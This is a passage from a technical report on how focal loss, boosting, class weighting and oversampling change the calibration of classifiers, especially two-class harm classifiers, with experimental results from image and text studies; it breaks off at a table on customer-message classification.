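Recalibration cannot separate inputs that have the same score, so hard example mining can destroy part of the ranking. Focal loss with two labels preserves the ranking in the ideal case. In practice, mining keeps a fixed number of examples, so the cut-off moves from batch to batch and the scores would probably bunch together at the ends of the range without being exactly equal.

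Boosting builds a classifier from many simple ones. After each round it raises the weights of the examples that the combined classifier gets wrong, and then trains the next simple classifier on the reweighted data. AdaBoost, the best-known version, minimises an exponential loss. With the label y written as +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless, and F for the combined output, the loss is e^(−yF). Its average over similar inputs is

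eta × e^(−F) + (1 − eta) × e^F

The slope is zero when e^(2F) equals the true odds, so the ideal output is

F = ½ × log[eta / (1 − eta)]

This is half the true logit. If a developer passes F through a plain sigmoid, the score odds are the square root of the true odds. The lock-picking prompts get score odds of 2, or a score of 0.67, which is as underconfident as the score produced by constant focal weights with gamma = 1. Doubling F before applying the sigmoid removes the error.

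### Class weights and oversampling

Developers often give rare harmful examples a larger weight or repeat them in the training data. Including every harmful example five times has the same effect on the average loss as giving each one a weight of 5. Neither method depends on how difficult an example is.

Let the harmful examples have weight a and the harmless ones weight b. With cross-entropy, the two sides balance when a × eta / q = b × (1 − eta) / (1 − q), or

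q / (1 − q) = (a / b) × eta / (1 − eta)

The score odds are the true odds times a constant. If a is larger than b, every score rises, including those already above 0.5.

Suppose 3.7 percent of a dataset is harmful and a developer oversamples those items until they make up 20 percent. The odds of drawing a harmful item rise by a factor of 6.5, from 0.038 to 0.25. A score of 0.5 then corresponds to true odds of 1/6.5, or a probability of about 13 percent, and a score of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of about 58 percent. The table compares this case with the methods that weight by difficulty.

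| Method | Ideal score when 80% of inputs are harmful | Ideal score when 1% are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Hard example mining, cut-off at p = 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Exponential loss, plain sigmoid | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Focal loss, gamma = 2 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| Constant focal weights, gamma = 2 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Harmful items oversampled 6.5 times | 0.96 | 0.06 |

Subtracting a constant from every logit, here log(6.5), or 1.87, corrects for oversampling. A developer who kept a record of the sampling can do this without labelled data. Temperature scaling cannot undo oversampling, because dividing a logit of 0 by any number leaves the score at 0.5.

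Class weights can also improve calibration if the mix of labels in the training data differs from the mix in traffic. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) describes weighting each label by its share in the new data divided by its share in the training data. If 20 percent of the training set is harmful but only 3.7 percent of traffic is, the weights are 0.185 for harmful examples and 1.20 for harmless ones. An operator who doesn't know the base rate can estimate the weights from an existing classifier's error pattern and its average output on unlabelled traffic. The method assumes that harmful and harmless traffic each look like the training examples with the same label, which is doubtful if the training set consists largely of attacks written to train the classifier.

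Focal loss is often used together with a class weight of its own, called alpha. Harmful examples get a weight of alpha and harmless ones 1 − alpha, so that

eta / (1 − eta) = [(1 − alpha) / alpha] × h(q) / h(1 − q)

where h is the function from the focal-loss correction. At q = 0.5 the two values of h are equal and cancel, which leaves a true probability of 1 − alpha, whatever gamma is. In their object detector, Lin, Goyal and colleagues paired gamma = 2 with alpha = 0.25, a setting that favours the background. A developer who copied both values into a harm classifier would find that a score of 0.5 meant a 75 percent chance of harm. Inputs with an even chance would score about 0.40, and a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would let them pass. With alpha at 0.75, a score of 0.5 would mean a 25 percent chance.

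Gamma moves scores toward or away from a fixed point, and alpha shifts that point. Correcting for both requires multiplying the logit by one constant and adding another, a method known as Platt scaling.

### Variants designed for calibration

Ghosh, Schaaf and Gormley (2022), in *AdaFocal*, found that no single gamma suits every level of confidence. When they trained an image network on CIFAR-10, a gamma of 3 left the least confident predictions overconfident, while a gamma of 4 or 5 made the middle ones underconfident. AdaFocal therefore adjusts gamma during training. It sorts predictions on a validation set into 15 equally large bins by confidence and gives each bin its own gamma, starting at 1. After each pass through the training data, it updates every bin:

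new gamma = old gamma × e^(confidence − accuracy)

If a bin has a gamma of 3, an average confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8, its gamma rises to 3 × e^0.1, or about 3.3. Gamma rises again if the bin is still overconfident after the next pass, and stops changing once confidence and accuracy match. Each training example uses the gamma of the bin that its p falls into. The method works only if changes in training confidence carry over to validation confidence, as they did in Ghosh and colleagues' experiments.

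If a bin stays underconfident, its gamma shrinks towards zero. Below 0.2, AdaFocal switches the bin to inverse focal loss, which gives easy examples more weight:

inverse focal loss = −(1 + p)^gamma × log(p)

At gamma = 1, its ideal score for the lock-picking prompts is 0.89, so it is overconfident where focal loss is underconfident.

Wang, Feng and Zhang, in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), proposed inverse focal loss for classifiers that developers recalibrate after training. They argued that focal loss lowers confidence on all examples and loses information about which ones are hard, and that temperature scaling cannot restore this information. In their CIFAR-10 test, ECE before scaling was 6.43 percent with cross-entropy and 3.00 percent with focal loss. After scaling, cross-entropy had the lower ECE, 0.95 percent against 1.39 percent. They reasoned that inverse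 focal loss, which does the opposite of focal loss, might preserve even more of this information, and reported that it did in some cases.

Inverse focal loss did less well in a later test. *Dual Focal Loss for Calibration* (Tao, Dong and Xu, 2023) compared seven training methods on ten combinations of dataset and network, and inverse focal loss had the lowest ECE after temperature scaling on only one of the ten. With gamma above about 3.5, the slope of the loss can also have the wrong sign, so that for some values of p training makes the correct label less likely.

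Tao and colleagues wanted to keep focal loss from making scores too low. Their dual focal loss uses the weight

(1 − p + r)^gamma

where r is the highest probability among the classes ranked below the correct one. A correct label with a close rival therefore gets more weight than one whose rivals are all far behind. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, this cut one network's ECE from 4.50 percent with focal loss to 1.08. AdaFocal did about equally well overall, and combining the two was usually better than either.

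The benefit may not extend to harm classifiers, because with two classes the only incorrect one has probability 1 − p. When p is above 0.5, the weight is 2^gamma times the ordinary focal weight. When p is below 0.5, no class is less probable than the correct one. Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* that the released code uses the ordinary weight whenever another class is more probable than the correct one. At gamma = 2, correctly classified examples would therefore get four times their usual focal weight, and misclassified ones would get no increase.

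Minimising that formula gives the lock-picking prompts a score of 0.74, which is much closer to 0.80 than the score from focal loss. But inputs with an even chance of being harmful would score either 0.63 or 0.37, because the weight jumps at 0.5. In a harm filter with a threshold near 0.5, this would push the most uncertain inputs to one side of the threshold or the other.

### Why opposite weightings can both help

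Whether a weighting improves calibration depends on the errors the classifier would have made without it. Ghosh and colleagues tested image networks and BERT, a language model they fine-tuned to sort newsgroup posts by topic. The table gives ECE in percent, with the best-fitting temperature in brackets. A temperature above 1 means the scores were overconfident, and one below 1 means they were underconfident. The focal loss in these tests used a gamma of 5 when p was below 0.2 and 3 otherwise.

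| | Cross-entropy | Focal loss | AdaFocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 17.2 (2.16) | 5.6 (1.17) | 1.4 (1.00) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2.9 (0.88) | 16.8 (0.74) | 1.9 (1.00) |
| 20 Newsgroups, BERT | 8.5 (1.44) | 8.6 (0.80) | 4.0 (1.04) |

On CIFAR-100, cross-entropy was very overconfident, and focal loss removed most of the calibration error. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, cross-entropy was already slightly underconfident, and focal loss made it much more so. AdaFocal switched all but the most confident bin to inverse focal loss at some point in training. With BERT, focal loss turned overconfidence into underconfidence and left the ECE almost unchanged.

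AdaFocal had the lowest ECE in 14 of 15 combinations of dataset and model before temperature scaling, and in 12 of 15 after it. But on ImageNet, cross-entropy with a fitted temperature had an ECE of 1.5 percent, lower than AdaFocal's 1.9. With BERT, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of cross-entropy to 4.5 percent, close to AdaFocal's 3.7, and the cross-entropy classifier made slightly fewer errors (16.1 percent against 17.2). A developer who can fit a temperature therefore gains much less from AdaFocal than one who can't.

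Zhou and colleagues approached the choice of weights through selective classification, in which a classifier may decline to answer when its confidence is below a threshold. They started from an earlier result about a confidence measure that perfectly separates right predictions from wrong ones. With such a measure, giving the right predictions full confidence and spreading the probability of the wrong ones evenly over all classes cannot increase the calibration error. They likened the even spread to declining to answer.

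They built a loss in which the weight depends on how an example's confidence ranks among the others. If G is the share of examples with equal or lower confidence, and c is the share that counts as low-confidence, the weight is

−log(1 − G) / c

up to G = c, and constant after that. With c at 0.75, an example at the 10th percentile of confidence gets a weight of 0.14, one at the 50th percentile gets 0.92, and all those above the 75th get 1.85. The least confident examples therefore have the least influence, the reverse of focal loss.

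Unlike the weight in focal loss, this weight depends on the classifier's confidence and not on whether the label agrees, a difference that matters more for the ideal score. All 100 lock-picking prompts have the same score, so the harmful and harmless ones get the same weight. If they rank above the cut-off, the ideal score stays at 0.8. If they rank below it, training can also reduce the loss by lowering confidence, which pushes scores somewhat towards 0.5.

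The new loss had the lowest ECE in six of ten combinations of image dataset and network, and tied for the lowest in a seventh. For one network on CIFAR-10, ECE was 2.62 percent with cross-entropy, 5.50 with focal loss, 3.89 with inverse focal loss and 0.92 with the new loss, but the new loss also lowered the network's accuracy from 94.0 to 92.8 percent. Focal loss had a lower ECE than cross-entropy in four of the ten combinations, and inverse focal loss in none.

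Zhou and colleagues' fitted temperatures show underconfidence with focal loss (0.7 to 0.9) and overconfidence with inverse focal loss (1.1 to 1.4), as the theory predicts, although their paper describes the two tendencies the other way round.

Focal loss probably helped less often in these tests because the networks trained with cross-entropy were less overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-50 trained with cross-entropy had an ECE of 7.2 percent in these tests, compared with 17.2 percent in the AdaFocal experiments. Zhou and colleagues kept the version of each network with the lowest validation loss, which tends to avoid the late stage of training when confidence keeps growing. A developer of a harm classifier could check for overconfidence by training once with cross-entropy and fitting a temperature. A temperature well above 1 would be a reason to try focal loss, and one near or below 1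 would be a reason not to.

### Mislabelled examples

Every method that favours hard examples also tends to favour mislabelled ones. If a reviewer marks a harmless recipe as harmful, a good classifier gives that label a low probability, so the recipe looks like a very hard example.

Suppose 100 similar prompts are all harmless, but one is mislabelled as harmful. Based on the ideal scores in the right-hand column of the earlier table, switching from cross-entropy to focal loss raises each prompt's score from 0.01 to 0.15. Oversampling raises it to 0.06, because it copies the mislabelled prompt along with the correctly labelled harmful ones.

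Focal loss gives mislabelled examples more relative weight mainly by shrinking the gradients of correctly labelled ones. Under cross-entropy, a mislabelled prompt with p = 0.02 has a logit gradient 49 times as large as that of a correctly labelled prompt with p = 0.98. Under focal loss the ratio is about 46,000, even though the mislabelled prompt's own gradient is only 11 percent larger than under cross-entropy. Exponential loss instead increases the mislabelled prompt's own gradient, which keeps growing as the classifier becomes more certain that the label is wrong.

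The damage from label errors may not change the predicted label, because with two labels focal loss puts each ideal score on the same side of 0.5 as cross-entropy. Label errors therefore matter more for a filter whose threshold is far from 0.5.

Methods for noisy labels usually give suspect examples less weight, the reverse of focal loss. Kimura and Hino describe one by Patrini and colleagues that uses the probability of each label being flipped into another. It combines the losses for all the possible labels so that the result equals, on average, the loss on clean labels. The developer has to know or estimate the flip probabilities, and estimating them from noisy data alone requires further assumptions.

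A developer cannot tell from a high loss alone whether an example is hard or mislabeled. A disguised request for a weapon and a harmless question with the wrong label can both have p = 0.02, and focal loss gives them the same weight. Having a second reviewer check the training examples with the highest loss would help to separate the two kinds before focal loss amplifies the labeling errors.

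## Experiments on image classifiers

Focal loss tends to calibrate image networks better than cross-entropy does when cross-entropy would make them overconfident, and worse when it would not. Fitting a single temperature to each network removes most of the difference in calibration. In most of these experiments, networks sorted photographs into ten or more classes, and none of the experiments involved harmful content, so any conclusion about harm classifiers is an inference.

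### The original comparison

Mukhoti and colleagues first traced how overconfidence develops during training. They trained a ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy for 350 passes through the training images. After the 150th pass, they cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to a tenth of its previous value. From then on, average cross-entropy and ECE both rose on test images, while cross-entropy broadly kept falling on training images. Misclassified test images accounted for the whole rise in cross-entropy, because the network grew increasingly confident in its wrong answers.

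The rise was much smaller with focal loss. Of the three values of gamma tested, 3 gave the best calibration and 1 the worst. The weights in the network's last layer were at first larger with focal loss than with cross-entropy, but the order reversed between the 150th and the 250th pass, as the gradient argument predicts.

Mukhoti and colleagues tested whether stopping training early would be a simpler remedy by comparing versions of each network from the points of best validation accuracy, loss and ECE. In each case, focal loss gave lower ECE and higher accuracy on test images than cross-entropy did. Choosing the cross-entropy version with the best validation ECE improved calibration but significantly increased test error.

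Their main comparison used four networks on each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and one on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They chose each temperature by trying values up to 10 in steps of 0.1 and keeping the one with the lowest ECE on validation images. The table gives ECE in percent, with gamma set to 3 for focal loss.

| | Cross-entropy | Focal loss | Cross-entropy, scaled | Focal loss, scaled |
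|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 17.52 | 5.13 | 3.42 | 1.97 |
| CIFAR-100, average of four networks | 18.22 | 5.01 | 3.75 | 2.33 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 4.35 | 1.48 | 1.35 | 1.42 |
| CIFAR-10, average of four networks | 4.13 | 1.51 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 15.32 | 1.87 | 5.48 | 1.87 |

Before scaling, focal loss had the lower ECE in all nine tests, by 8.5 percentage points on average. Scaling, which fits a single number, reduced the average gap to 1.0 point and eliminated focal loss's advantage on CIFAR-10.

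Temperature scaling alone was also slightly more effective than focal loss alone. Networks trained with cross-entropy and then scaled had an average ECE of 2.8 percent, compared with 3.1 percent for unscaled networks trained with focal loss, although focal loss did much better on Tiny-ImageNet. Temperature scaling also takes less computation, since changing the loss means training the classifier again. *h-calibration* (2025) lists this retraining among the drawbacks of methods that discourage confident outputs during training, and adds that these methods lack a direct theoretical connection to measures of miscalibration.

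Mukhoti and colleagues also tested other ways to curb overconfidence. Label smoothing trains the network towards slightly less than full probability for the correct class and shares the remainder among the others. MMCE adds an estimate of the calibration error to cross-entropy. The Brier loss uses the Brier score itself as the training loss. They also tried focal loss with a schedule that raises gamma from 3 to 5 for the hardest examples. These are the averages over the nine image tests:

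| Training method | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 11.6 | 2.8 |
| MMCE | 10.9 | 2.7 |
| Label smoothing | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Brier loss | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Focal loss, gamma = 3 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Focal loss with a schedule | 3.1 | 1.7 |

The Brier loss did almost as well as focal loss before scaling, even though it is proper. Mukhoti and colleagues computed confidence intervals by resampling the test images and found that the focal-loss schedule's lead was mostly significant, except against the Brier loss. Like focal loss, the Brier loss gives confident, correct predictions a much smaller gradient than cross-entropy does. A developer can therefore use it to slow the growth of confidence without making the ideal score underconfident.

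### What is left after temperature scaling

Komisarenko and Kull repeated the ResNet-50 tests with five training runs per setting. The table gives the ECE they measured after temperature scaling, in percent, with the fitted temperature in brackets.

| | Cross-entropy | Gamma = 1 | Gamma = 3 | Gamma = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.03 (1.72) | 1.05 (1.13) | 1.48 (0.77) | 0.66 (0.44) |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.01 (1.45) | 1.66 (1.15) | 1.28 (0.91) | 1.83 (0.65) |
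| Tiny-ImageNet | 5.57 (1.40) | 3.27 (1.20) | 2.21 (0.98) | 1.01 (0.85) |

On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, focal loss kept a clear advantage after scaling. On CIFAR-10 it was no better at gamma = 1 and worse at gamma = 3. Gamma = 7 gave the lowest ECE there, but that network misclassified 6.9 percent of test images, compared with 5.0 percent for cross-entropy.

The CIFAR-10 result at gamma = 3 agrees with that of Wang and colleagues. They explained theirs by saying that focal loss leaves less information for recalibration to recover, but this explanation cannot hold in general, because the other two datasets gave the opposite result.

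Differences of a few tenths of a point on CIFAR-10 are also too small to settle which loss is better. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) compared recalibration methods on five image benchmarks and found that their ranking changed drastically with the choice of calibration measure. Komisarenko and Kull put equal numbers of predictions in each bin, while the main results of Mukhoti and colleagues use bins of equal width, so their figures are not strictly comparable.

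Focal loss kept its calibration advantage after temperature scaling on the datasets with 100 and 200 classes, but not on the one with ten. A harm classifier usually has two classes. If the number of classes explains the difference, focal loss should improve calibration little or not at all for an operator who fits a temperature, but none of these image tests varied the number of classes alone.

### Where focal loss makes calibration worse

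Charoenphakdee and colleagues tested four networks with between 8 and 110 layers, training each one ten times at every setting of gamma from 0 to 3. On SVHN, a large collection of photographed house numbers in which the task is to name the digit, focal loss gave worse calibration than cross-entropy. Its scores were underconfident, and the correction formula greatly improved them. With the largest network on CIFAR-10, focal loss instead lowered the ECE, and the correction raised it.

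They then compared the two losses on 30 more datasets, using linear models and networks with one hidden layer. Focal loss did worse than cross-entropy on most of them, and the correction brought its ECE to about the same level as cross-entropy's. Models this small often have no overconfidence for focal loss to remove. Guo and colleagues cite a 2005 study that found the neural networks of that time were typically well calibrated on two-class problems, and they were surprised to find that modern networks were not.

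A large network can also be well calibrated without focal loss. In *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and its Impact on Refinement*, Singh, Bay and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and measured an ECE of 3.4 percent with cross-entropy and 8.2 percent with focal loss. Focal loss also raised ECE on ImageNet in the AdaFocal experiments, by a larger amount.

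Nong, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *A Smart Fridge with AI-Enabled Food Computing*, provide further but weak evidence against focal loss, from an object detector trained to recognise fruit and vegetables. Their reliability diagram showed severe underconfidence with two variants of focal loss and fairly good calibration with cross-entropy. However, they give no ECE figures, and elsewhere in the paper they describe the focal-loss models as overconfident.

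### How two opposite errors cancel

Charoenphakdee and colleagues explain the mixed results by arguing that overfitting makes a network overconfident on new data while focal loss lowers its confidence, so the two errors can cancel. Komisarenko and Kull also describe this cancellation. As gamma rises from 0, ECE falls until the two errors are about equal, and then rises.

If this account is right, the best gamma should be higher for networks that overfit more. Larger networks and smaller training sets both encourage overfitting, and the best of the four gammas changed accordingly:

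| Network | Training data | Gamma with the lowest ECE |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 | All of CIFAR-10 | 0 |
| ResNet-20 | All of CIFAR-10 | 1 |
| ResNet-110 | All of CIFAR-10 | 2 |
| ResNet-110 | 10 percent of CIFAR-10 | 3 |

The ImageNet results also fit this explanation, because there was little overfitting for focal loss to offset. Singh and colleagues report that their cross-entropy networks reached a training accuracy of more than 99 percent on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but only about 78 percent on ImageNet, barely above the 76 percent on test images.

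They also tested the two ImageNet networks on ImageNet-v2, a newer set of photographs collected by the same procedure as the original. Accuracy fell by about 13 percentage points with either loss. The ECE of the cross-entropy network rose from 3.4 to 8.1 percent, while that of the focal-loss network fell from 8.2 to 4.8 percent. Neither network was retrained, so the change in test images alone reversed which one was better calibrated.

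A harm classifier could behave the same way if real traffic is harder than its test set. Focal loss might then make its scores underconfident on the test set but better calibrated on real traffic. A temperature fitted on the test set would not have this effect, because it corrects only for the overconfidence found there.

The fitted temperatures allow a more exact check. If overfitting affects both losses equally, as Komisarenko and Kull assume, dividing the temperature for focal loss by the temperature for cross-entropy estimates the built-in temperature of focal loss. The table shows this estimate for gamma = 3, using averages over the networks of Mukhoti and colleagues ("original") and the five-run tests of Komisarenko and Kull ("rerun").

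| | Classes | Original | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1.00 / 2.48 = 0.40 | 0.77 / 1.72 = 0.45 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 1.10 / 2.23 = 0.49 | 0.91 / 1.45 = 0.63 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 1.0 / 1.4 = 0.71 | 0.98 / 1.40 = 0.70 |

The two sets of experiments agree closely on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet but less well on CIFAR-100. They agree on CIFAR-10 even though the networks in the rerun were much less overconfident to begin with. The built-in temperature is closer to 1 on the datasets with more classes, as the formulas for two, three and four classes suggest, but the datasets also differ in difficulty.

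For two classes, the formula gives 0.27 at gamma = 3, and the only two-class test by Mukhoti and colleagues, which used text, gives 0.28. A harm classifier that needed a temperature of 2 after cross-entropy would therefore need about 0.54 after focal loss. Focal loss would have changed it from clearly overconfident to clearly underconfident.

The cancellation account also explains why two combinations work badly. Charoenphakdee and colleagues trained networks with both label smoothing and focal loss, and ECE rose sharply with gamma because both methods lower confidence. They also tried fitting the temperature by minimising focal loss on the validation images. This gave a worse ECE than not rescaling the scores, because focal loss is lowest at an underconfident score. A developer who trains with focal loss should therefore fit the temperature by minimising cross-entropy or ECE.

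### Focal temperature scaling

Komisarenko and Kull proposed a recalibration method that divides the logits by a temperature, converts them to scores, and then applies the correction formula for focal loss. The gamma in this formula can differ from the one used in training, and the developer picks it together with the temperature on validation data. The method also works on networks trained with cross-entropy. A negative gamma makes the correction lower confidence instead of raising it.

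The extra setting reduced ECE on all three datasets:

| Training loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.03 → 0.71 | 3.01 → 2.13 | 5.57 → 3.66 |
| Focal loss, gamma = 3 | 1.48 → 0.93 | 1.28 → 1.23 | 2.21 → 1.63 |
| Focal loss, gamma = 7 | 0.66 → 0.61 | 1.83 → 0.99 | 1.01 → 0.96 |

Each cell gives the percentage with ordinary temperature scaling, then with focal temperature scaling. Focal temperature scaling improved the cross-entropy results a good deal in every case, which suggests that part of the advantage focal loss keeps after ordinary scaling comes from the limits of a single temperature. But even with the extra setting, cross-entropy still did worse than focal loss on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

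The best temperature varied almost linearly with the second gamma, so the effects of the two settings partly overlap. With two classes, the effects are almost the same because the correction formula is nearly identical to temperature scaling. Focal temperature scaling should therefore give a harm classifier almost no benefit beyond that of ordinary temperature scaling. An operator who needs a second setting would do better with Platt scaling, which can also change a score of 0.5.

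### The curvature explanation

Kimura and Naganuma (2024), in *Geometric Insights into Focal Loss*, argue that focal loss leads training to weights where the loss has lower curvature, meaning that it rises less sharply when the weights move away from their trained values. They conjecture that this lower curvature is what improves calibration.

The experiments used several kinds of network, trained on CIFAR-100 at a range of gammas. As gamma rose, the curvature on validation data fell steadily, while ECE fell at first and then rose. ECE was lowest at a gamma of about 3 or 4 for most of the networks and at about 10 for a vision transformer, which has the same type of architecture as language models.

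They also trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy plus a penalty on curvature, to separate the effect of curvature from that of focal loss. A stronger penalty gave a lower ECE. This is better evidence than the steady fall in curvature, because focal loss multiplies the curvature term in their derivation by (1 − p)^gamma. If they measured the curvature of focal loss itself, this factor would account for some of the fall even if the network had not changed. However, the penalty could have worked by reducing overfitting in general, which would make curvature part of the cancellation account rather than an alternative to it.

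The value of 10 is not a good basis for choosing gamma for guard models, even though they are also transformers, because it comes from a task with 100 classes. Focal loss lowers confidence less with 100 classes than with two.

### Accuracy and the order of predictions

Training with a new loss can change how a two-class classifier ranks inputs, which temperature scaling cannot do. The image experiments do not directly compare how well the two losses separate harmful inputs from harmless ones in a two-class filter, but they provide related evidence on error rates and on whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

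Focal loss raised the error in some tests and lowered it in others, usually by a small amount. Mukhoti and colleagues found that gamma = 3 raised the error on CIFAR-10 by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points for all four networks, but lowered it on CIFAR-100 for three of the four, by as much as 1.3 points. Komisarenko and Kull also measured a higher error on CIFAR-10 and a lower one on Tiny-ImageNet. The error rose most when Charoenphakdee and colleagues trained ResNet-110 on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 data, from 24.9 percent with cross-entropy to 28.1 percent at gamma = 3. Harmful examples are often scarce too, so a developer should check for a similar loss of accuracy.

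Singh and colleagues studied refinement, by which they mean how well a network's confidence separates its correct predictions from its incorrect ones. They measured it with an AUROC, here the chance that a random correct prediction has a higher confidence than a random incorrect one. Focal loss lowered this figure in eight of nine combinations of dataset and network. Some examples, in percent:

| | ECE, cross-entropy | ECE, focal loss | AUROC, cross-entropy | AUROC, focal loss |
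|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 4.8 | 3.5 | 90.9 | 84.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 93.8 | 92.4 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 8.5 | 3.1 | 87.1 | 86.6 |
| CUB-200, ResNet-50 | 6.7 | 4.2 | 87.0 | 85.6 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3.4 | 8.2 | 86.8 | 85.2 |

The losses were below 2 points except for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. The test on CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, is the closest of these to how developers build guard models, because the network had already learned from other images. Focal loss improved calibration on CUB-200 but slightly worsened refinement and slightly reduced accuracy, from 81.5 to 80.6 percent.

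Singh and colleagues reason that methods of this kind simply reduce confidence, which crowds correct and incorrect predictions together. Focal loss must have changed the order of some predictions, or changed which ones were wrong, because squeezing all the confidences into a narrower range keeps their order and so cannot lower an AUROC. With two classes, the ideal focal-loss score preserves the order, so any loss of refinement in a harm classifier would have to come from imperfect training.

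Refinement matters most to a filter that sends uncertain cases to people. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, by Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, describes catching errors by filtering out low-confidence predictions as a primary practical purpose of calibrated confidence. Suppose an operator sends every prompt with a score between 0.3 and 0.7 to a reviewer. With good refinement, most of the classifier's mistakes fall in that band. As refinement worsens, more of them fall outside it, where the filter acts without review. Recalibration cannot fix this because it does not reorder the scores.

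Focal loss looks better on inputs unlike anything in the training data. Mukhoti and colleagues tested CIFAR-10-trained networks on house numbers from SVHN and on CIFAR-10 images with heavy noise. They measured how often a network's scores had higher entropy, meaning more uncertainty, on an unfamiliar image than on an ordinary one. The table gives this measure, the AUROC, in percent.

| | Cross-entropy | Focal loss, gamma = 3 | Focal loss with a schedule |
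|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, ResNet-110 | 61.7 | 96.7 | 90.8 |
| House numbers, Wide-ResNet | 96.8 | 98.2 | 98.3 |
| Noisy images, ResNet-110 | 77.5 | 82.3 | 85.1 |
| Noisy images, Wide-ResNet | 81.1 | 82.2 | 87.1 |

Temperature scaling changed the cross-entropy figures by less than 2.5 points and mostly lowered them, so it did not substitute for focal loss here. The large gain on house numbers is less impressive than it looks because it occurred with only one of the two networks, and the Brier loss reached 94.8 percent in the same test.

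The benefit also did not extend to a milder change in the data. On two newer test sets built to resemble CIFAR-10, Singh and colleagues found that focal loss lowered the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones, from 86.2 to 80.6 percent on one and from 83.4 to 77.7 percent on the other. A disguised harmful request is probably closer to this milder change, because it resembles the ordinary prompts on which the classifier is confident.

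## Experiments on text classifiers, including harm classifiers

Focal loss moves the scores of two-class text classifiers towards 0.5, as the theory predicts, and at gamma = 3 it can move them much too far. Whether this helps depends on how overconfident the classifier would have been with cross-entropy. Several groups have trained harm classifiers with focal loss, but most published figures only on how well the classifiers detect harmful text, so there is little direct evidence on their calibration.

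### Film reviews and newsgroup posts

Alongside their image tests, Mukhoti and colleagues trained two text classifiers, neither of which started from a pretrained language model. One classifies sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) as positive or negative. The other assigns each post in the 20 Newsgroups dataset to one of 20 discussion groups. The table gives ECE in percent before and after temperature scaling, with the fitted temperature in brackets.

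| | SST | SST, scaled | 20 Newsgroups | 20 Newsgroups, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 7.4 (1.8) | 2.6 | 17.9 (3.4) | 2.4 |
| Gamma = 1 | 6.8 (1.6) | 3.3 | 15.1 (2.6) | 2.1 |
| Gamma = 2 | 3.1 (1.0) | 3.1 | 12.1 (1.6) | 3.2 |
| Gamma = 3 | 16.1 (0.5) | 1.8 | 8.7 (1.5) | 3.5 |

On SST, gamma = 2 roughly cancelled the network's overconfidence, and temperature scaling found no temperature better than 1.0. At gamma = 3, the scores were so underconfident that ECE was more than twice as high as with cross-entropy. The schedule that Mukhoti and colleagues recommend, which raises gamma for the hardest examples, also did worse than cross-entropy, with an ECE of 9.2 percent.

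SST is the better guide to harm filters because harm classifiers also choose between two labels, and focal loss shrinks the logits most when there are only two. Based on the fitted temperatures, a sentence with a 90 percent chance of being positive would score about 0.98 under cross-entropy, 0.90 under focal loss with gamma = 2, and 0.75 with gamma = 3. A filter with a threshold of 0.8 would act on that sentence in the first two cases but not in the third.

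The size of the shift only partly fits the theory. The ratio of the focal-loss temperature to the cross-entropy temperature is close to the two-class formula's prediction at gamma = 3, but it is 0.89 at gamma = 1 and 0.56 at gamma = 2, where the formula predicts 0.56 and 0.36. The match at gamma = 3 may therefore be partly due to chance. The temperatures are rough because Mukhoti and colleagues picked each one in steps of 0.1 by comparing ECE on only 872 validation sentences.

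After temperature scaling, the network trained with focal loss at gamma = 3 had a lower ECE on SST than the one trained with cross-entropy, 1.8 percent against 2.6. With 1,821 test sentences, the sampling error in the accuracy alone is about 0.8 points, so this gap could be chance. The average cross-entropy on the test sentences after scaling was better for the network trained with cross-entropy, 0.41 against 0.46. Average cross-entropy falls when scores are better calibrated and also when they separate the two labels better. The SST results therefore give a developer who can fit a temperature no clear reason to prefer focal loss.

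On 20 Newsgroups, focal loss improved the calibration of the unscaled scores. The cross-entropy network was extremely overconfident, and even gamma = 3 removed only part of that overconfidence. The error rate also rose from 26.7 percent with cross-entropy to 29.3 percent at gamma = 3. After scaling, cross-entropy had the lower ECE.

In the AdaFocal experiments, BERT was much less overconfident on the same task, and focal loss barely changed its ECE. Guard models also start from pretrained language models, so BERT is the closer comparison.

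### Customer messages at Amazon

Wang, Balazs and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Imbalanced Classifiers with Focal Loss*, tested the loss on a classifier that reads what a customer writes about a return and decides whether the item is defective. The task resembles harm filtering in that the labels are imbalanced and a chatbot acts when the score passes a threshold. The training labels came from logs of past conversations and contained some errors. For testing, people labelled 1,013 messages by hand. The classifier was an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time.

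| | Cross-entropy | Gamma = 1 | Gamma = 3 | Gamma = 5 | Gamma = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (percent) | 83.6 | 82.4 | 83.1 | 83.4 | 81.6 |
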